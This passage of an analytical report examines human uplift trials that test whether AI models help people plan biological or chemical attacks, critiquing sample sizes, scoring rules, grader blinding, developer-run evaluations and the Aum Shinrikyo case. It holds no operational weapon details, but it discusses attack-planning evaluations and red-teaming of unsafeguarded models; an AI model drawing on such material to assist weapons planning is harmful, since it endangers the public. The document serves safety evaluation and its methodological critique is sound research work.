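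Averages can also hide effects on a few unusually capable people. Marcus argued that a single malicious expert who overcomes the last obstacle could be enough for a catastrophe. A group of 25 provides little evidence about such people. Even if nobody in the group reaches a dangerous level, the share of similar people who would reach it could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

The early studies were also less independent of one another than they look. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in the studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Gryphon misjudged which parts of an attack are hard, all three studies could share the mistake. Walsh raised the separate problem that a company testing its own model has an interest in the result. But outsiders usually cannot get a version of the model without safeguards unless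 the company provides it.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and conduct a biological attack. It would be safer to say that nobody had demonstrated an increase. They also write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase. But their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's cells with a model scored slightly lower on average than those without one.

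The results also became outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published a year after OpenAI's study, repeated the finding that several models had not significantly improved on plans made with the internet alone. It also noted that OpenAI had since raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium because its newer o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Most companies released new models faster than they ran new trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The entries for OpenAI and Meta were "None", presumably because the institute was not counting tests of older models.

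## Why did the trials of 2025 and 2026 find uplift?

The one trial on the Future of Life Institute's list, which Anthropic reported in May 2025, had a very different result from the trials of 2024. People who planned a biological attack with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The company's later tests with PhD scientists also showed gains, though graders found serious errors even in the best work. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the trials had also changed.

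### The trial of the Claude 4 models

Anthropic published the result in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. It gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet sources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, including its research tools, but no advice on how to use them. Each group had eight to ten people, hired through the firms SepalAI and Mercor. Participants seem to have worked alone. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition.

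| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic does not explain the ± figures. If they are 95% margins, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be between about 1.6 and 5.3. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the range is about 1.8 to 4.1. They are probably not standard errors, because standard errors this large in such small groups would mean that scores were spread almost as widely as a percentage scale allows. On either of the first two readings, the Opus 4 gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

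Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or below, and thought a ratio of 5 or above would mean significant additional risk. This trial could not have produced a ratio of 5, because the internet-only group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have had a ratio of 4. A ratio of 2.8 corresponded to a score of 70%, seven points more than Opus 4's users achieved.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. In a September 2025 post about the trial, Anthropic added that plans made with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only plans.

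Anthropic calls this a controlled trial, but the system card does not mention random assignment or whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans Claude had helped with. If the trial lacked random assignment or blind grading, that could have widened the 38-point gap but is unlikely to have produced all of it.

### From novices to PhD scientists

By 2026 Anthropic was protecting its best models as if they could help novices, and its new trials mostly tested whether the models could help people with PhDs. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology task. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed.

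| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | about 11.6 (unofficial figure) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic's text gives no average for the internet-only group. The figure of 11.6 comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, and is only approximate, since the page's figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's. Anthropic does say that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with only the internet.

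Mythos Preview improved the protocols, but by the rubric's standard none of them was complete or would have worked. The best one written with the model still had two critical failures. Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the model's users averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged more than twice that. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), a press article, likewise reports that experts with Anthropic's models worked faster and wrote better protocols, but that every protocol contained errors that would make a real experiment fail.

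Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its users made one more critical failure on average. Anthropic warns that conditions differed between the trials. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days. The gap may also be due to chance. It is nearly half as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so not every difference between trials can safely be credited to the model.

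In a second test, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and judged the results similar to those with earlier models. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this test, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

For its next test, reported in the June 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic recruited five teams much like RAND's red cells. Each team of three had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. (Fable 5 has safeguards for general release, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model for approved users.) The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Anthropic calls this an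 uplift trial, but here too it describes no teams working without the model. The teams' own impressions are a weak substitute for that comparison. In RAND's study, the red cell with the lowest score had also said that its chatbot was giving it the information it needed.

Anthropic's trial on chemical weapons compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but no scores. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could lower its average considerably.

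The largest claim about time saved comes from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with experts in language models, gave each pair Mythos 5 and 16 hours, and asked them to design a way to protect a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Sixteen hours is two working days, so this would be 20 to almost 50 times as fast. But nobody did the task without AI to test those estimates.

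Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease and three a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". By chance alone, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three generalist pairs, although the graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists'. Every pair in both exercises had a model, so Anthropic would also need to test pairs of each kind without one to show that the model closed a gap between specialists and generalists.

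### What had changed since 2024?

Anthropic attributes the uplift to better models. In a footnote to its September 2025 post, it refers to a 2023 experiment "with a similar research design", evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference, and writes that the best models of mid-2025 were substantially better than those of late 2023. Both trials compared graded plans made with and without a chatbot, but RAND's planners worked in threes for up to seven weeks, and their chatbots could refuse to help.

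The new result reflects a larger measured gap, not a larger sample. Anthropic's groups were about as small as RAND's and much smaller than OpenAI's groups of 25. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, RAND's average scores were about 32 for internet-only plans and 29 for plans made with a model, while Anthropic's were 25 for internet-only plans and 63 for plans made with Opus 4. The comparison is loose because the tasks and rubrics differed. Still, the internet-only groups did about equally badly in both studies, and most of the difference is in the scores of the groups that used a model.

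OpenAI's 2024 trial helps to narrow down the reasons. Its experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, a detailed rubric and only a few hours, and they gained less than one point out of ten in accuracy. So those three features were not enough to produce a large gain with GPT-4. (The experts may well have gained something, in which case the change since 2024 is from a small effect to a large one.)

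One possible reason is that the models were stronger. Researchers can isolate the model's effect by giving different models to similar people, with the same task and rubric. Anthropic has done this over a fairly short period. Opus 4's users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4's, a gap that is probably not due to chance on either reading of the ± figures. However, the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested in the previous round, had a ratio of 1.53. In the 2026 virology trial, Mythos Preview's users made fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6's. None of these comparisons goes back to 2023, which would require a new trial that included an old model such as GPT-4.

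Comparing one model with and without its safeguards would show whether removing them explains the uplift. Anthropic made this comparison for Claude 3 in 2024, and only the version without safeguards gave any uplift, which was minor. In the 2025 trial, all the Claude users had versions without safeguards. The result therefore measures what the models could do and probably overstates what an ordinary customer could get from them. In a separate exercise, Deloitte's experts questioned the Claude 4 models with and without safeguards, but Anthropic did not report the findings for each version.

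**Finer rubrics.** A rubric that gives credit for partial progress can reveal a gain that a coarse scale misses, but it can also exaggerate the gain if it rewards mere detail. Researchers could check by grading the same plans with both the old and new rubrics. Anthropic came close when it reported Sonnet 3.7's ratio under Deloitte's updated rubric, but the Claude 4 system card does not give the ratio under the old rubric for comparison. The drop in critical failures is somewhat reassuring, since adding detail to a plan does not correct a fatal error.

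The trials of 2025 and 2026 may also have found uplift because people had more practice using chatbots by then. Researchers could test this by training a random half of the participants, or by measuring experience beforehand and comparing the gains of beginners and skilled users. Anthropic does not report doing either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that skill could matter a great deal. According to the press article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on a difficult virology test, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. But in Anthropic's virology trial, Mythos Preview alone did only slightly better than the biologists who used it. Perhaps those biologists were better at using models than the novices were, or the newer model needed less guidance. The press article reports that the team behind the laboratory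 trial by Hong and colleagues is particularly interested in testing "AI power users".

RAND tried to put someone with relevant biology experience in every red cell, whereas Anthropic describes its 2025 participants as novices. Novices have more to learn from a model, but they are also less able to notice when it is wrong. A clean comparison would give novices and experts the same model in one trial. OpenAI recruited both in 2024 but gave only the experts a version of the model that did not refuse requests. Anthropic's PhD biologists also gained from its models, so uplift isn't limited to novices. But the biologists had a different task, so their results cannot show which group gained more.

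The two-day deadline may also have contributed, since RAND's planners had far longer. OpenAI's and Meta's participants had only five or six hours and showed no clear gain, so a short deadline is not enough to produce uplift. But it could have increased the advantage of a better model. None of these trials tested the same model with two different deadlines.

Of the possible explanations, stronger models have the best evidence. When Anthropic changed the model and kept most of the rest the same, average scores differed by 21 points, whereas removing the safeguards from Claude 3 had made only a minor difference. Stronger models probably account for much of the change, though nobody can say what share. It would help if another organisation repeated the comparison, ideally with a 2023 model in one group. Evidence from elsewhere is mostly about other questions. Reflection's trial compared two recent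 models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 on what models could write, which does not show how much they help a person.

### From a trial result to a safety decision

Anthropic's policy in 2025 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. Anthropic tested models mostly to rule out this ability. If it could not rule this out, Anthropic would add the protections without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

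Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the mark of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the mark to rule out ASL-3. The other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and it did better than its predecessor on long virology tasks. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. As a precaution, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including automated filters that block a narrow class of harmful content. It released Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, without them.

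Epoch AI, an independent research institute, concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that tests of this type are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It nevertheless calls the decision on ASL-3 "largely justified", because the tests made the risk plausible and could not settle the matter. This seems right, since a company can reasonably add a filter on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to claim that a model enables terrorism.

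In 2026 Anthropic used two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic has not declared that any of these models definitely crossed CB-1. It says this is difficult to judge with full confidence, so it protects the models as if they had. It applied the CB-1 protections to Mythos Preview even though the biologists who used the model in a trial fell far short of the mark for a notable result.

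The decision on CB-2 was harder. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The crop-protection exercise was its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have crossed it. Several experts also said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist. But it rarely produced new ideas, and it often continued with plans after finding flaws in them. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist in most areas, but still added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research and let only approved users access Mythos 5's biological abilities.

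Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 between April and June. In April, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to develop and use such weapons. Anthropic wrote that, read very literally, this definition would cover Mythos Preview and many other models just because they made people more productive, and that it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to new weapons.

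The new wording mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds a lot like significant help. In Anthropic's defence, it had announced the problem openly, and the new definition may well be closer to what it had always meant, since an earlier version of its policy also referred to world-class expertise. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it, and a reader who saw only the two verdicts of "not crossed" would miss that the test had changed.

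### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that tests its own model can influence the result in many ways, even without dishonesty. It chooses the tasks, the participants, the version of the model and the score that will count as worrying. It also loses money if a bad result delays a release. Anthropic reported a large gain and then added protections, which does not look like an attempt to hide risk. But a company that sells AI may benefit from appearing to have an unusually powerful model, so an alarming result isn't automatically trustworthy.

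Anthropic's decision in July 2026 not to run uplift trials or expert red-teaming on Claude Opus 5 shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable than Mythos 5 overall, although it performed about as well on automated biology tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic based this judgement partly on a protein-design project that it gave once to Mythos 5 and twice to Opus 5. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one attempt by Opus 5 produced 17 and the other none. The difference is large, but three attempts are few, and the Opus 5 attempts used an early version of the model. A trial with people could have tested Anthropic's judgement.

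Automated tests are also becoming less informative. According to Epoch AI, models now get nearly perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A test that every new model passes cannot show which models are more dangerous, so developers rely more on a small number of experts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model with ASL-3 protections, but thought the assessment process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

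Developers usually respond to these worries by bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic hired Deloitte to grade the Claude 4 trial, and said it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners, including results it considered too sensitive to publish. It also worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on red-teaming for an earlier system card. For Mythos 5.1, the firm Frontier Design Group helped run the crop-protection exercise. Outside evaluators can disagree with the developer, but a test is not fully independent when the developer pays them and decides what to publish.

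*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on the website of a group called MCNAIR, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but said the conclusion depended too much on subjective grades from perhaps fewer than ten experts. In chemistry, for example, two experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few ratings, replacing one expert could change the overall impression.

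They also suspected that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it was. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. They could judge only the public evidence, so their agreement does not confirm that the unpublished results support the decision.

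Some gaps in disclosure would be easy to fill. Anthropic has good reason to keep the tasks and plans secret, but it could safely explain its ± figures and say whether it assigned people at random. OpenAI released its raw scores in 2024, and Gupta and colleagues disclosed that their grading was blind. For material that must stay secret, the MCNAIR reviewers suggest letting an outside assessor see everything behind a decision and publish a conclusion. They cite as a model a review of one of Anthropic's broader risk reports by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and they want the same for every major release.

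## What does a plan's score measure, and whom do the planners represent?

Even an outside assessor who could read every plan would depend heavily on the grades, which only record what experts think of a text. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a classic paper on the idea. People who read the results of a planning trial want to know about danger, but the grades describe documents written by people who aren't dangerous.

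### What can a grader check?

The physicists who reviewed the Livermore design in 1967 had an easier job. They could calculate how a device would behave, and their laboratory had designed and tested real ones, so a calculation or a past test could show that a reviewer was mistaken. The laboratory's test group knew enough to write up results for a device that nobody had built. Dobson and colleagues recount that when the experiment formally ended in September 1968, the laboratory briefed the designers on the history of nuclear explosives and took them to the Nevada Test Site.

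A biologist who grades an attack plan has much less evidence to use. She can check its facts and steps against the published literature, but no computer code can predict whether this planner would keep a culture alive, and nobody is allowed to carry out the plan to find out. Gupta and colleagues concede that their experts' judgements were "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded".

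Their study of 527 planners shows how far such judgements can diverge. Experts estimated each plan's chance of success as a percentage. For biological plans made with the model, technical experts put the average chance of dispersing the agent as intended at 7%, and the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%. Operational experts, who had studied terrorism or worked against it, put these chances at 25% and 19.6% for the same plans.

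Both groups were supposed to judge the whole plan, but each may have seen the flaws in the part it knew and assumed the other part would work. If so, the true chance of success is lower than either group thought. For example, a plan with a 7% chance of working scientifically and an independent 25% chance of working operationally would succeed less than 2% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. They did so in 23 of the plots, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties, which was the aim in the study's vignette. A true success rate above about 3% is therefore unlikely. The technical experts' 2.6% fits that record, while the operational experts' figure is about six times too high. The comparison is loose because many real plotters may have wanted fewer victims, but an expert's percentage is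 clearly not a measured probability.

### Disagreement, blinding and fluent prose

Averaging several grades reduces random error. If one expert's grades typically miss by two points, and the errors are independent, the average of four experts' grades will typically miss by one. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all four make. RAND's adjudicators mostly agreed from the start, which is evidence that their grading was consistent but not that it was accurate, because eight people can all believe that a hard step is easy.

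An average can also hide disagreement between experts. Gupta and colleagues had two technical and two operational experts grade each plan, and brought in another expert if two scores were at least three points apart on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points apart on a likelihood. Two experts could therefore put a plan's chances at 10% and 39% without triggering another opinion, and the average of about 25% would represent neither view.

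Blinding prevents graders from favouring one group, provided the plans don't reveal who wrote them. In this study, everyone filled in the same form in the first person, and facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". This dealt with the obvious clues, but graders may still recognise a chatbot's style. It is hard to say which way that would bias the result, because graders would overstate uplift if they mistook fluent, orderly prose for competence and understate it if they distrusted machine-written prose.

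Gupta and colleagues told graders not to penalise brief bullet points if the planner could evidently have added detail with more time. This reduces the reward for length, but it makes graders guess what a planner knew but didn't write down. A simple check on blinding is to ask graders to guess which plans a model helped with and see whether they beat chance. Gupta and colleagues report no such check. Researchers could also have an editor put every plan into the same plain style, though the editor might accidentally fix an error or add one.

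### One pair of plans under several scoring rules

Suppose graders agree completely about two plans, one made with only the internet and one made with the internet and a model. On RAND's scale from 1 to 9, the internet-only plan gets 3 for biology and 3 for operations because it has a serious error in each, and either error would make it fail without substantial revision. The plan made with a model gets 5 for biology because its science is better, but 1 for operations because it has an error there that no revision could fix.

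Each plan has five steps. In the internet-only plan, the first three are right and the last two are wrong. In the plan made with a model, only the second is wrong.

| Scoring rule | Internet only | With model | Apparent effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the two grades | 3.0 | 3.0 | None |
| Geometric mean of the two grades | 3.0 | 2.2 | Harmful |
| Correct steps, out of five | 3 | 4 | Helpful |
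| Correct steps before the first mistake | 3 | 1 | Harmful |
| Critical failures (fewer is better) | 2 | 1 | Helpful |

If every plan in a trial looked like one of these two, the researchers could report a gain, a loss or no difference from the same grades, depending on which rule they used. This is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing the plans.

Each rule suits a different idea of how attacks fail. Mouton and colleagues chose the geometric mean because an attack needs both workable biology and workable operations, and they considered a plan that scored 3 on both more worrying than one that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other. They gave the example of Theranos, whose plans to offer blood tests to a wide public looked feasible only to people who believed in the technology. OpenAI's accuracy rule gave no credit for steps that depended on a missed one, which assumes that the attacker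 never notices the gap.

Gupta and colleagues used almost the opposite rule, telling graders to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This shows where a model helps, even in a plan that would fail at the outset. However, a gain on any single measure was enough to meet their test for uplift, so a model could pass by improving one stage of a plan that would still fail. Experts also rated the whole plan separately.

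Counting critical failures makes sense if an attacker can find and correct errors, because a plan with one critical failure is then closer to working than a plan with ten. If the attacker follows the plan as written, a single critical failure is enough to make it fail, so additional ones make no difference.

RAND published both grades for every plan, so readers can check whether its choice of rule for combining them mattered. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than internet-only plans, whether the grades are combined with the geometric mean or the ordinary average. Using only the weaker of each plan's two grades, on the theory that a plan is as good as its worst part, reduces the gap to exactly zero. RAND's main finding of no clear difference holds under all three rules, though some details change. Model B's deficit shrinks from 0.56 points to 0.19, and the Vignette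 3 cell with model A drops from second-lowest of the 12 to lowest.

### From a score to a chance of success

A 20% higher score does not mean a 20% higher chance of success. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of working, so the whole plan works about 3% of the time. If a model raises each step's chance by a fifth, to 60%, the plan works almost 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. If the model raises only one step's chance by a fifth, the plan's chance also rises by a fifth. If the plan also needs a sixth step that is impossible, it will fail however much the other steps improve.

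Those three cases could all produce the same 20% rise on a rubric. Nobody has carried out the plans to find out how points correspond to probabilities of success, and an extra point need not add the same probability everywhere on the scale. A plan that moves from 2 to 3, for example, may only go from absurd to bad and still be unlikely to work.

A **floor effect** occurs when a task is so hard that nearly every plan scores near the bottom of the scale, which makes differences between plans hard to see. The vignette can cause this. RAND's adjudicators found Vignette 1 the hardest biologically because anything short of full success counted as complete failure, and its three plans averaged 2.69. Vignette 2 had more modest aims, and its plans averaged 4.22. Still, RAND's internet-only plans averaged 3.52 on a scale that goes up to 9, so a model had plenty of room to raise the scores.

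Gupta and colleagues counted a gain on a percentage measure as material only if it was at least 10 percentage points. The technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if they had given plans made without it no chance at all, the gain would have been 2.6 points, about a quarter of what the rule required. A tenfold increase in the chance of mass casualties, from 0.26% to 2.6%, would therefore not have counted as material.

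Other measures, such as accuracy and completeness at each stage, could still have shown a gain in biology, but none did by the study's standard. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. (Amazon added protections after this result and reports that the model was below its thresholds in a retest.) The biology result is therefore some reassurance about the quality of the plans, but much weaker evidence that the model did not multiply a small chance of catastrophe.

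### Real planners: the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Even if experts graded every plan correctly, the plans would still be the work of volunteers. Looking at people who attempted real attacks helps us judge how much that matters.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. It had also spent years working on biological weapons, which apparently harmed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former members, some on death row. The team published its study as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), with a second edition in Japanese, *オウム真理教* (2012).

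The study describes the limits of its interviews. Prison visits lasted half an hour at first and later an hour, the interviewers could not record them, and only two of the team spoke Japanese. The head of the biological programme never spoke to the team, so their account of the programme depends on what his colleagues remembered, in some cases 20 years later.

Aum had far more money and people than anyone in a planning trial. Bleek says in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. (Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so his account is not independent of it.) The head of Aum's biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. By contrast, the lone attacker in Amazon's biological vignette had $7,500, and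 the people playing him had six hours on the first day.

Aum avoided ordinary suppliers of biological material, presumably because an order might be traced. After police arrested three of its leaders in autumn 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even lax and intermittent policing considerably hindered the programme. Participants in a planning trial can write about avoiding detection, but they never have to destroy their own work because they expect a raid.

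Secrecy also limited the cult's expertise. A small group of leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it hidden but cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma.

Aum's internal culture made things worse. Its hierarchy could start projects and pay for them quickly, but it gave control to people who were poorly placed to judge the science. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, another study of the failure, argues that a "paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere" does not favour sound scientific judgement. Aum's leaders isolated and killed dissenters, whereas RAND's planners could dispute the premise of their vignette on page one and risk only a lower score.

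The cult kept going despite accidents, and after its first biological attacks failed in 1990, it tried a different agent and then returned to the first. At the study's launch, according to Fox News, Danzig compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who can keep shooting blanks. Danzig and colleagues regard the biological failures as a warning, because Aum's success with sarin also followed many failures.

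That seems right for chemical weapons, but the biological programme shows that a group trying again must also learn what went wrong. Aum tested one of its products on mice, and the cult's doctor thought the result left some doubt about whether it worked. Bleek thinks that solving any one of the programme's problems would not have saved it, because several others would have remained. Danzig and colleagues talked to the people involved and still cannot say for certain which problem was responsible. An adjudicator, who must predict from a plan alone which flaws would be fatal, has a harder task.

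Aum is a single, unusual group, so it cannot represent all attackers, but it faced several pressures that a planning trial leaves out.

### Who takes part in the trials?

None of the stand-ins in these studies closely matches that description. Livermore's physicists were unusually able, and RAND's planners were professional researchers playing terrorists. OpenAI tested students and PhD biologists separately. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, partly through professors and university mailing lists. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 produced work the study could use. People who accept such an invitation certainly differ from people who want to kill strangers, and probably also from those who ignore the invitation.

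Gupta and colleagues excluded people with too little or too much skill. They argue that someone with no scientific education could not act on a model's guidance. They also argue that people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect.

The second argument is weak. Random assignment would put skilled people in both groups, so their existing ability would raise both averages and not the difference between them. Aum is also a counterexample to the claim that skilled people need no help. The head of its biological programme had far more education than Amazon's study allowed, and he failed. He may have lacked the "hands-on feel" that Danzig said growing bacteria takes, in a remark quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Gupta and colleagues have a better reason for their choice: under most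 company safety frameworks, the question is whether a model newly enables non-experts. But a study designed for that question shouldn't be used to reassure anyone about trained biologists.

Participants also need a reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that proper incentives may dramatically affect how well people perform. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. An hourly wage reliably gets people to take part, but it doesn't give them the determination of someone who has devoted his life to an attack.

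### Would a more realistic trial find more uplift, or less?

Unrealistic participants matter for uplift only if they change the gap between the groups. Most of the differences between volunteers and attackers could plausibly change it in either direction:

| How attackers differ | Why a trial might overstate uplift | Why a trial might understate it |
|---|---|---|
| They have months or years | Without a model, they have time to find the same facts | With a model, they have time to learn to use it and check its answers |
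| They fear being caught | They may avoid a chatbot whose provider keeps records | A chatbot can replace specialists they dare not recruit |
| They are more determined | They finish searches that an internet-only volunteer would abandon | They keep questioning the model after a volunteer would stop |
| They can try again | They can correct their mistakes without a model | A model can help them work out why an attempt failed |
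| They may have poor judgement | They may ignore a model's good advice | They may have more mistakes for a model to correct |

The time limits in the short trials probably inflate their estimates of uplift. Much of a chatbot's benefit is the time it saves, which matters less to an attacker with two years than to a volunteer with six hours.

The most worrying reason these studies could understate a model's help is that secrecy makes it hard to recruit experts. Aum could not bring in more experts without telling more people what it was doing. A capable model would offer some of that expertise without adding a person who might talk, and a group that ran the model on its own computers would not have to worry about a provider's records. RAND's cells were supposed to include a member with biology experience, and Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in other fields. These designs supply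 the expertise that a secret group might find hardest to get, so they could miss one of the main ways a model would help.

### When do the errors cancel?

A good defence of these trials is that errors shared by both groups partly cancel. If every grader is one point too generous, plans that deserve 3 and 4 get 4 and 5, and the difference is still one point. If none of the volunteers thinks like a terrorist, that should lower the scores in both groups. A trial can therefore measure the difference between groups fairly well even when its scores are poor guides to the danger of any one plan. This is its main advantage over a red cell with no comparison group.

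Errors that affect only one group don't cancel when the groups are compared. STREAM points out that search engines now have AI built in, so "internet only" may include some help from a model. Participants who know each other may also share a chatbot's answers between groups. Both would raise the internet-only scores and make uplift look smaller. A grader who recognises and rewards a chatbot's prose would make uplift look larger.

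Even shared errors can change a result expressed as a ratio. In the example with generous graders, the apparent gain falls from 33% to 25%. If graders are so severe that they give every unworkable plan a 1, the gap disappears.

Cancellation also fails when the model helps some people more than others. Suppose a model adds three points to the plans of very determined users and nothing to anyone else's. The average uplift is then three points multiplied by the share of determined users:

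- In a trial where 10% of participants are that determined, it is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points.
- Among attackers, if 90% are that determined, it is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points.

The trial would be properly randomised and its average would be correct for its participants, but it would understate the uplift to attackers by a factor of nine. A trial can also overstate uplift. If a model helps only unskilled people, a trial with novices will find a large gain that a group with a trained biologist would not get.

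Gupta and colleagues found a sign that such differences are real. In at least one type of attack, using the model to write a new plan had the opposite effect from using it to revise an old one, and both effects were statistically significant. If the model's effect can change direction with how people use it, it may well also vary with who uses it.

Researchers can test whether uplift differs between kinds of participant by measuring skill and motivation beforehand and comparing gains. However, to detect a difference in uplift between two equal subgroups that is as large as the overall effect, a trial needs about four times as many people as it would to detect the overall effect itself. No trial can recruit people who actually intend mass murder, so researchers will always have to judge how far results from volunteers apply to attackers.

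*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes that uplift studies abandon formal hypothesis tests and instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do. By Gupta and colleagues' count, its pilot had five people in each group, hardly enough to settle whether uplift occurred. A good description can show whether a model supplied a missing idea, saved an hour or led someone astray, and such details are easier to apply to a different kind of attacker than an average is. But without a comparison, researchers can only collect striking examples, which RAND had tried to avoid. RAND's combination of scores, chat logs and interviews seems better than either scores or description alone.

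### Plans that outsiders cannot grade

Researchers have good reason not to publish attack plans, so outsiders cannot read and re-mark them as they could the work in most fields. They can recalculate RAND's averages from its published scores or apply a different statistical test to OpenAI's data, but they cannot check whether a plan that got a 3 deserved it, whether the graders missed a fatal error, or whether the plans made with a model were merely better written.

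Danzig and colleagues faced a similar problem with their account of how Aum made sarin. They left that appendix out of the study published by the Center for a New American Security, but said that suitable readers could request it from the center. Researchers who run planning trials could likewise have a second panel of vetted experts grade a random sample of the plans under the same secrecy, without knowing the original scores. The panel could then publish how closely its grades matched the originals and whether the measured uplift changed, without revealing the plans.

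## Does a better plan make an attack more likely to succeed?

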